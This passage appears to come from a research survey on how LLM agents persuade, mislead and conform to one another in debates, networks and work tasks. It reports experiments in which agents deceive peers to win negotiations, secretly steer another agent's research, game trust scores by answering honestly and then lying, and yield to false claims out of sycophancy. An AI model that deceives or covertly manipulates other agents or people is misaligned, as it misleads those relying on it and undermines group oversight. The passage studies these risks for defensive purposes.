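| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
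| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the answer hidden, all four models still worked out the original city while naming the wrong country. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the city's signal brought back the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% when strengthening an unrelated city's signal. Strengthening the original city's signal had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

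This is the best evidence that some agents concede without abandoning what led to their original answer. Ni and Zou don't claim that the agents still believe that answer, and a model may compute the city automatically from the question. The agents that gave in also showed more of a signal for a city associated with the peers' answer, so they weren't just saying something false while their view stayed the same.

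A strong signal for the original city is evidence of a concession, but a missing signal doesn't show that the model changed its view. When the researchers ordered agents to state a particular answer, without trying to persuade them, the signal nearly vanished in three of the four models.

### Finding the moment of persuasion

Probes can also track persuasion turn by turn. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, had GPT-4o write about 100 dialogues in which persuasion succeeded and 100 in which it failed. They fed these to Llama-3.2-3B and trained a probe on its activations to tell the two kinds apart. In new dialogues between models, the probe detected the clearest signs of persuasion in the last one or two turns. In conversations between people about donating to charity, the signs were clearest in the middle, since those conversations usually ended with small talk.

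In one failed attempt to persuade someone to donate, the probe's estimate of persuasion dropped sharply when the person declined, then rose again at "Have a nice day!" The probe had apparently learned to treat friendliness as a sign of persuasion.

Llama-3.2-3B read these dialogues without taking part in them, so its activations show whether a model can recognise persuasion in a text, not whether the target changed its view. The method could still help screen large numbers of conversations with closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see.

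Liu and colleagues, who trained a small persuader on scenarios from healthcare and finance, questioned the target itself. After each turn, they copied the conversation, asked the target three yes-or-no questions in the copy, and then discarded it so that the questions didn't affect the dialogue. One asked whether the target was more open to the proposal than before. The score for each question was:

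score = probability of "yes" − probability of "no"

With the trained persuader, all three scores rose from near −1 to about +0.7. With the untrained persuader, the target came to agree that the persuader understood its concerns, but the openness score stayed negative. Conversations that ended in agreement had diverged from the rest within two or three turns.

These scores, which the paper calls implicit beliefs, are closer to a finer measure of stated belief, because they come from a model that is playing a character and reporting on itself. They can also rise without changing the target's decision. A persuader trained with twice as much weight on the scores brought the target's scores to a similar level, but won full agreement in 30% of conversations, compared with 52.5% for the persuader trained with the lower weight.

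A probe can accurately detect information in a model's activations that the model hardly uses. Batra and colleagues could tell from Qwen's activations whether a prompt described a peer as a professor or as a member of the public. Yet calling the peer a professor raised the odds of the peer's answer over the model's own by only about 8%, compared with about 75% for changing the peer's stated track record from poor to strong.

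The property a probe measures can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual answers from false ones. Over a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the probe's classifications on that topic reversed, while those on general science questions stayed mostly the same. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the classifications flipped back and forth with the role. The researchers think this reflects role-play rather than a change of belief. If a probe's classifications reverse after persuasion, the model may therefore have only taken on a different role.

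The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Because it varied with model size, the internal measurements here, which all come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, may not apply to the large closed models. Outsiders can usually examine only what those models write.

### How a changed answer can outlast a conversation

A false claim can keep affecting a model if it stays in the model's context, if an agent saves it to memory, or if it ends up in training data. The direct evidence is about context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate safety questions and moral dilemmas for up to ten rounds, then tested them with the debate still in their context. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. For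 Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%, so a model's actions may change even when its stated position mostly stays the same.

Batra and colleagues ran some debates for twelve rounds. By the end, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reconsidered alone. The peers repeated their case every round, so this doesn't separate a lasting change from constant reminders. It does make the agents' agreement less informative. For three agents, the researchers calculate:

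effective number of independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2 × correlation between the agents' correctness)

After twelve rounds, this was between 1.02 and 1.07, so three agreeing agents were worth barely more than one.

Traces of the original answer can also persist. Among the Qwen3.5-4B agents that sided with the wrong peers in every round, Ni and Zou's signal for the unstated fact fell from 0.86 in the first round of pressure to 0.54 in the third, but didn't disappear.

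An agent's saved notes should have much the same effect, though none of these experiments included them. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's message as the model's own earlier response, without changing a word, the odds that the model chose that message's answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. An agent that records a peer's claim in its notes as its own conclusion might therefore trust the claim more than it did when the peer made it.

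Of these routes, only training data changes the model's parameters, so its effects would remain even if someone deleted every conversation and note. Tan and colleagues showed that training on dialogues can change how easily a model is persuaded. But none of these studies trained a new model on conversations in which another model had accepted a false claim, then checked whether the new model repeated the claim.

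## How false beliefs spread through groups and chains of agents

A model that accepts a false claim can pass it on to other agents as its own conclusion. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how one agent's mistake can become a group's consensus in this way. The claim enters the other agents' contexts, they take it as evidence, and they repeat it in their messages. An agent that receives the claim from three peers may count them as three sources, even if two of them got it from the first.

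An agent can repeat a claim without adopting it, as when a reviewer quotes a wrong figure to reject it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) therefore counts an agent as having adopted an error only if the agent commits to it or builds on it. The paper says a false consensus exists only when the share of such agents stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds in a row. How easily an error becomes a false consensus depends partly on which agents read which others' messages.

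### Chains, broadcasts and debates

If a false claim enters a system whose agents would all answer correctly on their own, we can roughly estimate the risk from p alone, the chance that one wrong peer overturns a correct answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's scripted experiments, p averaged 11.2% on MMLU and 42.5% on SimpleQA. The estimates below assume that agents react independently of each other.

In a chain, each agent reads only the message from the agent before it. An agent that rejects the claim passes on the correct answer, so the claim has to win over every agent in turn:

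chance that k agents in a row switch = p^k

In a broadcast, one agent sends the claim to all the others at once. If five agents read it and then vote, the wrong answer wins when at least three of them switch:

chance of a wrong majority = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| What happens | p = 11.2% | p = 42.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain: three agents in a row switch | 0.14% | 7.7% |
| Broadcast: at least three of five agents switch | 1.2% | 36% |
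| Broadcast: at least one of five agents switches | 45% | 94% |

The last row matters if the agents act separately instead of voting. For example, if each agent answers its own customers, one agent switching is enough to do harm.

The chain looks safest because it tests the claim again at each step, but this requires every agent to consider the question for itself. An agent writing a report from another agent's notes may never question a date in them, so the date passes through untested. A chain also gives little protection against a claim that enters near the end, where one agent changing its answer decides the outcome. Zhao and colleagues also studied persuasion over several hops, and describe influence that both spreads and decays along the way.

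Over repeated rounds of debate, agents face more pressure to switch as more of their peers adopt a false claim. If five agents read a false claim about a SimpleQA question, about two switch on average. In the next round, the other three hear the claim from three agents, the original one and the two that switched. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, models gave up 54.9% of their correct SimpleQA answers when three peers were wrong and one was right, compared with 42.5% for a single wrong peer. The increase in a real debate would probably be smaller, because the three remaining agents have already rejected the claim once.

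*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that discussed whether spiders approach people. Four started with the right answer and three with the wrong one, and all were between 55% and 63% sure. The agents kept repeating a weak explanation, that spiders head for the nearest cover. By the third round, the group had settled on the wrong answer, and several agents were more than 70% sure of it. One of them justified its answer by saying that the explanations converged, so it treated the agreement itself as evidence.

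### Agents with the same weaknesses

The weakest part of these estimates is the assumption that agents switch independently. If no agent ever switches on half of the questions, and each agent switches 22.4% of the time on the other half, the average is still 11.2%, but the chance that three agents in a row switch is 0.56%, four times the earlier estimate. In the extreme case, the agents are copies that all switch together, so the chain and the vote both fail 11.2% of the time on MMLU and 42.5% of the time on SimpleQA.

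Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that models give up some answers much more easily than others. When a model had abandoned an MMLU answer after facing one wrong peer, it also abandoned that answer when facing four wrong peers in 73.4% of cases, compared with 14.7% for answers it had kept when facing one. Copies of the same model would tend to be vulnerable on the same questions.

Copies of a model also make the same mistakes without communicating. Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One copy got 75.1% right, and a majority vote of all five got 76.2%. If the copies' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 90% of the time. All five gave the same answer to 79% of the questions. The researchers turned off random variation in the models' choice of words, which makes copies as alike as possible,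 so other groups may vary somewhat more.

### One agent that never moves

The calculations so far treat each message as a single test. To follow a discussion over many rounds, researchers have borrowed models of opinion from the social sciences. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest of these in 1974. In his model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model so that each person's starting opinion continues to influence their later ones.

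Take five agents who all read each other's messages. An opinion of 0 means full confidence in the right answer, and 1 means full confidence in a wrong one. One agent stays at 1 whatever it hears. The other four start at 0. In each round, they give weight w to the average opinion of their four peers and the remaining weight, 1 − w, to their own starting opinion. They all follow the same rule, so they always share the same opinion, x:

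new x = (1 − w) × 0 + w × (1 + 3x) / 4

The discussion settles when the new x equals the old one:

x = w / (4 − 3w)

With w = 0.5, the four agents settle at 0.2. With w = 0.8, they settle at 0.5, halfway to the wrong answer. With w = 1, they gradually adopt the one immovable agent's answer in full, reaching 0.94 after ten rounds and eventually settling at 1.

The result depends on where the remaining weight goes. If the four agents gave it to their current opinion instead of their starting one, they would move more slowly but would still end at 1 for any w above zero. In this model, giving weight to its starting opinion in every round protects an agent, while changing its mind slowly only delays the outcome.

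Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, worked out the general case and tested it on language models. In the press release, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (idw, 2026), Abedini compares the attacker to a neighbour who keeps claiming that you make noise at night. The attacker only sends ordinary messages and never gives in, without taking over the other agents or changing their instructions.

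The attacker's place in the network also matters. In a star network, one agent sits at the centre and the others communicate only through it, much as an orchestrator agent hands out work to specialists. The table shows the average opinion of the other four agents in a group of five once the discussion has settled, calculated with Abedini and colleagues' formulas. Everyone but the attacker again starts at 0.

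| Attacker's position | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre of a star | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Edge of a star | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

### Testing the theory on language models

Abedini and colleagues ran groups of agents on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a task. The researchers gave one agent in each group, the attacker, a wrong answer and told it to defend that answer for ten rounds. They counted how often another agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions the group got right without an attacker.

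In groups of six, the attack succeeded 65% of the time with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% when everyone read everyone, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. The theory predicts this order, but the sizes fit less well. In the formula, the others settle at w when the attacker is at the centre, so a success rate of 65% suggests a w of about 0.65. With that value, the theory predicts 0.27 when everyone reads everyone and 0.14 for an attacker at the edge, both lower than the observed rates. The comparison is rough because a success rate counts changed answers, while the formula describes average opinions. One possible reason for the gap is that a persistent, assertive agent gets more than an equal share of its peers' attention.

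The researchers also asked every agent in every round how likely it thought each option was. Friedkin and Johnsen's model, with its weights fitted to the data, accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these estimates, depending on the language model and task. When the researchers fitted it to the first part of each discussion and used it to forecast the last three rounds, it accounted for 77% to 97%. The discussions usually settled in under ten rounds, though, so a forecast that nothing would change after round seven might also have done well.

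They then tried to reduce the attacker's influence with trust scores. The system's owner gave every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers, then attached a score to each agent's messages. The other agents had instructions to follow high-scoring peers over a simple majority. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with these scores. In the last two columns, the attacker answered the warm-up questions honestly and then lied.

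| Model | No defence | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, honest warm-up | Updated scores, honest warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |

The fixed scores worked well until the attacker exploited them. Without a defence, gpt-oss-120B had been the hardest model to mislead, but it then became the easiest, probably because it followed the instruction to trust high scorers. Checking the agents again on a random fifth of the later questions undid most of the damage, but three of the five models were still worse off than with no scores. The defence also needs questions whose answers the owner already knows, and an attacker that lied about only one topic might never fail such a check.

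### What else moves a group

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, came to a different conclusion about stubbornness. They ran discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each agent started with an assigned stance. The researchers then tested which ingredients a mathematical model needs to predict how the agents' opinions move:

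next opinion = a × own current opinion + b × neighbours' average + c × own starting opinion + d × built-in opinion

The built-in opinion is a single value that all copies of a model drift towards on a given topic. Including it cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on the starting opinion (c) was never above 0.04, while the weight on the built-in opinion (d) was between 0.17 and 0.37. For Llama on gun control, the weight on the neighbours (b) was 0.004, so the agents hardly influenced each other.

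This seems to contradict Abedini and colleagues, whose model relies on the starting opinion. But their agents started with their own answers, so their starting and built-in opinions were largely the same. Probine and colleagues separated the two by assigning stances, and the assigned stances faded. Together, the results suggest that an agent resists persuasion better when it defends what the model would say anyway than when it defends a stance assigned by a prompt. This is uncertain because the estimated built-in opinion may also reflect the prompts and how the researchers scored the agents' posts.

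A model's correct built-in opinions help a group recover from a false claim. But a group of copies of the same model can converge on a built-in misconception they share, even with no attacker present.

A group's beliefs can also drift because agents write and read imprecisely. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how a degree of belief changes when a model expresses it in words and another agent turns the words back into a number. Each model distorted the number in its own way. The GPT models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, and Llama 4 Scout shifted them all downwards. In groups that only averaged opinions, these distortions accumulated into a confident, wrong consensus, while groups anchored to their starting opinions drifted little.

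The anchor limits how far repeated errors can shift opinions. Suppose every message is read as 0.02 lower than its writer meant, and all the agents start at 0.50. Agents that adopt their peers' average opinion fall by 0.02 each round and reach 0.10 after 20 rounds. Agents that give half the weight to their starting opinion level off at 0.48.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated up to 10,000 agents and found that how well connected the network was didn't explain what the group ended up believing. Groups running on four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims. This suggests that choosing a different model may protect a large group more than changing how its agents are connected. The connectedness finding is compatible with Abedini and colleagues' result, because overall connectedness describes the whole network, while their experiments changed the position of one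 stubborn agent within it.

### Debates between honest agents

A discussion can go wrong even when no agent is stubborn or hostile. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. The agents answered alone, then read each other's answers and reasoning and revised their own over two rounds. The table shows the accuracy of the group's majority vote before and after the debate for half of the groups tested. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

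| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

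Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons across ten groups and three tasks, including every comparison on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, since each run used only 100 questions, but several losses are large. Agents gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, and they were most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. Telling the agents they would earn a payoff for correct answers didn't help.

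Wynn and colleagues had no comparison in which agents reconsidered without seeing their peers' responses, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Hao and colleagues included this comparison. They took the questions on which their five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and asked each copy to answer again under three conditions: alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

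| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% |

More than half of the individual improvement came from reconsidering alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the peers' reasoning corrected the majority vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would credit the debate with an improvement that the agents could have made without talking to each other.

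The controls also give a cleaner measure of conformity. Among the agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer after seeing peers' answers without reasons. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. If we counted only how often agents come to agree, all three kinds of change would count as equally successful.

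These results come from a single round among copies of one older model, so they don't rule out larger gains from debate in other groups. A fair test would compare debate with asking the same agents to think again.

### One debater who argues for the wrong answer

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put one adversarial agent into debates. Its coherent, confident and misleading arguments lowered the system's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Generating several arguments and picking the best made the attack stronger, as did looking up documents to support an argument, although both techniques normally improve answers. Both can make a false claim look better supported, even when the documents are poor. Simple warnings in the prompt didn't reliably help.

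In a scripted test, Hao and colleagues similarly found that models adopted a peer's wrong answer more often when the peer gave an argument tailored to the question. On questions chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, it adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasons and 87% of the time when the peer gave a plausible false explanation written for that question. The explanation also raised the rates for the other two models tested, from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

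An early study showed that an agent can spread a falsehood without being instructed to lie. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one agent to support its statements with real or invented evidence, then edited its parameters so that it gave a false answer to a particular question. It then chatted with four ordinary agents. The ordinary agents gave the false answer in 38% to 51% of cases on one set of questions, depending on the model, and the rate rose over successive turns. For Vicuna, one of the three models, the rate was 42% with the evidence training and 23% without it.

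The edited Vicuna agent gave the false answer 99% of the time on its own, but 63% of the time after talking to the others. The others may have partly corrected it, or the long chat may have disturbed the edit. Either way, it didn't behave like the agent in the theory, which never changes its view.

Ju and colleagues also stored the chats in a searchable archive, as an agent with long-term memory might. When ordinary agents later looked up the relevant chat, they gave the false answer in 27% to 51% of cases, even though the edited agent was no longer present. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording where each stored claim came from. That would at least let an agent notice when several entries in its memory come from one source.

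Some models rarely change their answers, even when no attacker is involved. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok 4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Yet Qwen named Grok's reasoning as the cause of a changed verdict 324 times, while Grok named Qwen's only 10 times. A developer could easily mistake a model's reluctance to change its answer for expertise.

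### Group size, rounds and a mix of models

In theory, adding honest agents weakens an attacker's influence only if each agent then gives the attacker less weight. When every agent reads all the others and weights them equally, four honest agents with w = 0.8 facing one attacker settle at 0.5, while nine settle at 0.31. If the attacker instead keeps a quarter of the weight each agent gives its peers, the honest agents settle at 0.5 however large the group is. Adding agents also doesn't help against an attacker at the centre of a star network.

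The experiments agree that size helps, but less than equal attention would predict. Abedini and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded less often as groups grew from four to eight agents, and that the benefit was smallest with the attacker at the centre. Kraidia and colleagues found that adding agents didn't reliably help. In Ju and colleagues' chat rooms, the ordinary agents gave the false answer in these shares of cases:

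| Agents in total | Observed | Predicted with equal attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% (used to set w) |
| 3 | 41.2% | 30% |
| 5 | 42.3% | 17% |
| 10 | 28.8% | 9% |

The prediction is only a rough guide because it treats the share of false answers as an average opinion. Still, the gap is large and in the same direction as the gap in Abedini and colleagues' results. The edited agent always spoke first in these chats, which may have given it extra influence. It spread the claim less when it spoke last, at least for Vicuna and Gemma. For all three models, it spread the claim most when the speaking order was random.

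More rounds of discussion don't reliably help either. They give a false claim more chances to spread, as in Ju and colleagues' chats, and Wynn and colleagues found that accuracy often kept falling from one round to the next. Agents that had kept a correct answer in the first round were less able to keep it in the second. In the averaging models, extra rounds only move the group closer to the belief it would eventually settle on. Ending a discussion early limits the harm if that belief is false, but loses some of the benefit if it is true.

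Using different models should make errors less correlated, but a mixed group may also include weaker members. In Wynn and colleagues' study, the group with one of each model gained 5.6 percentage points on MMLU from debating, one of the best results in the study. But its final accuracy was 63.4%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% and the best mixed group reached 81.0% after debating. To find out what diversity itself contributes, researchers would need to compare mixed groups with groups of identical models whose members are equally accurate on their own.

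### When discussion corrects errors

The averaging models don't account for whether a belief is true. An agent who is right and an agent who is wrong influence the group equally if they are equally stubborn and get equal attention, so the group improves only if the members who are right are more stubborn or get more attention.

Real discussions seem to favour the truth slightly. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose first answers had equal support among their peers. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33% of incorrect agents with at least one correct peer switched to the right answer, while 24% of correct agents switched to a wrong one. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. The gap was about the same with and without reasoning, so better arguments may not explain it. Correct agents may just be surer of their answers.

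A modest advantage like this can't do much if nobody in the group has the right answer. Among the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% had mostly correct peers. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of four peers were right.

| Correct peers | Agent's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.6% |
| One of four | 14.0% |
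| Two of four | 61.2% |
| Three of four | 89.2% |

The jump comes when the right answer stops being a minority view. The experiment's design explains part of it, because the second correct peer replaced a supporter of the leading wrong answer, while the first did not. But the third correct peer also replaced one and added much less (28 points compared with 47). That looks more like a tipping point than the steady change of an averaging model.

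Discussion therefore works best when several agents have reached the right answer separately, but a majority vote would often find that answer anyway. Debate could add the most when only one agent has the right answer, but these agents did worst in that case. To persuade its peers, that agent needs something they can check. This may be why Wynn and colleagues' groups gained more often on school mathematics, where an agent can redo a calculation, than on commonsense questions, where it often can't.

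## Agents at realistic work, in tests and in deployment

Agents at work often have documents and tools to check what other agents tell them, so they might be harder to mislead than models answering quiz questions. Smith and colleagues tested this in five work settings with 2026 frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. The agents still influenced each other, most of all when instructed to deceive.

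In each run, one agent tried to get a particular outcome from another. It was instructed to use persuasion, deception or coercion, except in baseline runs, where it did the same job without any of these instructions.

In three of the settings, one agent had to approve or reject another's work, and the instructions raised the approval rate by an average of 31 percentage points for deception, 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. Part of each increase may come from an uneven design. A baseline run ended with the reviewer's first decision, but in the other runs a rejection didn't end the attempt, so the reviewer had up to four chances to approve. If it had an independent 10% chance of approving each time, four chances would raise approval from 10% to 34% without any influence:

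1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

A reviewer that has just rejected something will probably reject it again, so the real contribution of the extra chances is likely to be smaller. They also can't explain why deception did better than persuasion, because both methods allowed them.

Models differed widely around these averages. Persuasion clearly raised approval in 29 of 50 combinations of persuader, target and setting, lowered it in one, and made no clear difference in 20. In four more combinations, the target never approved anything, with or without persuasion. Some of the 20 unclear results could be real but modest effects, since the test for each combination could reliably detect only effects of at least about 13 to 25 points.

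The instructions didn't cleanly separate persuasion from deception either. The persuasion prompt ruled out making things up, but 57% of persuasion runs in these three settings contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. When the researchers asked afterwards, the persuaders acknowledged saying something false in only about a third of those runs, so some of the claims may have been mistakes. Persuasion had a similar effect (18 points) without the runs that broke the rules, so the false claims don't seem to explain most of the effect.

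### Two assistants arrange a meeting

In the other two settings, the agents were peers. In one, two assistants had to agree on an hour for a meeting between their users, and each could see only its own user's calendar. For example, one user wanted 11:00 and the other wanted 13:00. Each choice clashed with something important in the other user's calendar, but both users were free at 9:00. Every pair of calendars had one such compromise.

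The first assistant scored 1 for its user's preferred hour, 0.5 for another free hour, and 0 for an hour that clashed or for no meeting.

| First assistant's instructions | Got preferred hour | No meeting | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiate fairly (baseline) | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

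After the researchers adjusted for which models faced each other, deception raised the score by 0.28 to 0.29, depending on which runs they counted. Agents using persuasion got their preferred hour far more often than agents negotiating fairly, but failed deals cancelled out the gain. Coercion had the same problem, though a configuration error stopped its runs after 8 messages instead of 12, and some might have ended in a deal with more time.

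The gains from persuasion may also come partly from stubbornness. The persuading assistant was told to hold out for the preferred hour, and the baseline assistant wasn't. In every run that ended without a meeting, the first assistant had held out to the end. The comparison between persuasion and deception is cleaner, because both assistants were told to hold out and only one was allowed to lie. Permission to lie added about 0.28 points.

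Deception probably worked so well here because the target assistant couldn't see the other calendar, so it couldn't check whether a meeting on it was really immovable. A model that withstands pressure can still be easy to mislead about facts it can't see. In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target accepted the other side's preferred hour in 1% of persuasion runs and 53% of deception runs. It offered a compromise in 94% of the persuasion runs, but the persuader usually turned it down, and 62% of the runs ended with no meeting.

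### Steering a fellow researcher

The last setting copied a real type of automated research, in which agents look for ways to train a strong AI model using labels from a weaker one. Two agents worked on different ideas in a shared workspace and posted their findings on a forum. In the persuasion runs, one agent had a secret goal of drawing the other away from its line of research, but was not allowed to invent results. Another model then rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the target's work had moved towards the persuader's idea. A rating of 0.5 or more counted as a change of direction.

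Persuasion raised the rate of such changes by 21.36 percentage points on average. The rate rose clearly in 12 of the 23 pairs of models and fell clearly in none. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked with a copy of itself, the increase was over 62 points. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller OpenAI models had little or no detectable effect as persuaders.

The number of working sessions also mattered, so short tests could easily miss this kind of influence. In one pair, the target had changed direction in 3 of 15 runs (20%) after eight sessions and in 64% of 207 runs after sixteen.

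The persuader's ideas were plausible research topics, though, and a sensible researcher might well switch to one after reading a colleague's results. In one of the three scenarios, the target was told at the start to explore several approaches, so it had no firm position to give up. The result shows that one agent can steer another's work through ordinary posts, but it doesn't show that the work got worse.

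### Whether a new opinion changes later work

A persuasive conversation might also affect tasks that have nothing to do with it. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persuasion Propagation*, mostly with agents running on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Agents in two groups first gave their view on a controversial topic, such as research into altering the climate. One group read an argument for the opposite view and the other read a neutral text, and the researchers asked them to commit to the position they had read. They then wrote a program or researched an unrelated question on the web. A third group went straight to the task.

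| | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding: time | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |
| Coding: average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Web research: time | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Web research: different pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Web research: different sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The paper reports that, compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion made web research take 56% longer and increased the number of sites visited by 16.3%. Compared with no conversation, the agents took 15% longer and visited about the same number of sites. In most rows of the table, the result for the neutral conversation is the one that stands out. The neutral text may have changed how the agents worked, in which case the persuasive text had less effect than the reported increases suggest.

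The agents that changed their view also behaved much like those that read the same kind of argument and didn't, which suggests that the conversation affects later work whether or not the agent accepts its argument. This probably explains the paper's other main finding, that susceptibility to persuasion doesn't predict the size of the later change in behavior. When the researchers varied the agents' personas and the persuasive tactics, the combinations that more often produced a lasting change of stance didn't reliably produce larger changes in coding or research.

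The experiment may also have been too noisy to detect a relationship. For coding times and many of the other measures, the standard deviation was larger than the average, and the later tasks came from only five coding problems and five research topics.

In another test, the researchers skipped the conversation and told the agent that it believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents told they believed it made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told they disbelieved it and 4.3 for those told neither. So assigning a belief reduced searching, whereas the persuasive conversation had increased it relative to the neutral one. An opinion may well influence unrelated work, but the direction of the effect wasn't consistent across these experiments.

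### A judge that hears both sides

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, models judged 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so none had an uncontroversial right answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model versions, some overlapping with those four, decided who should win.

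Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so every advocate would win about half the time if only the merits of the case mattered. But the better advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The gap was usually larger when the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o.

The researchers also swapped the order of the two sides to see if the winner changed. In a separate test, the judge first decided without reading any arguments, then read only GPT-5.1's case for the opposite result.

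| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | New order changes the winner | One-sided argument changes the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

As the judge, DeepSeek changed its decision after most one-sided arguments. When it read arguments from both sides, it usually picked the same winner in either order, so it wasn't simply agreeing with whatever it had read last. But the winner was nearly always the party with the more skilled advocate.

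GPT-5 nano has the lowest persuasion rate in the first column, but the other columns suggest that it could hardly tell the arguments apart. Changing their order reversed its decision slightly more than half the time. A low persuasion rate can therefore result from either good judgement or very poor judgement.

The format of the one-sided test also affected the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see its own first decision and the opposing argument arrived as a reply from the user, it changed its decision in 55% of cases instead of 11%. GPT-5.1 became slightly harder to persuade in the same format. The researchers attribute Claude's result to sycophancy. This is plausible because the argument was the same in both formats, but Claude could also tell from the new format that someone disagreed with it.

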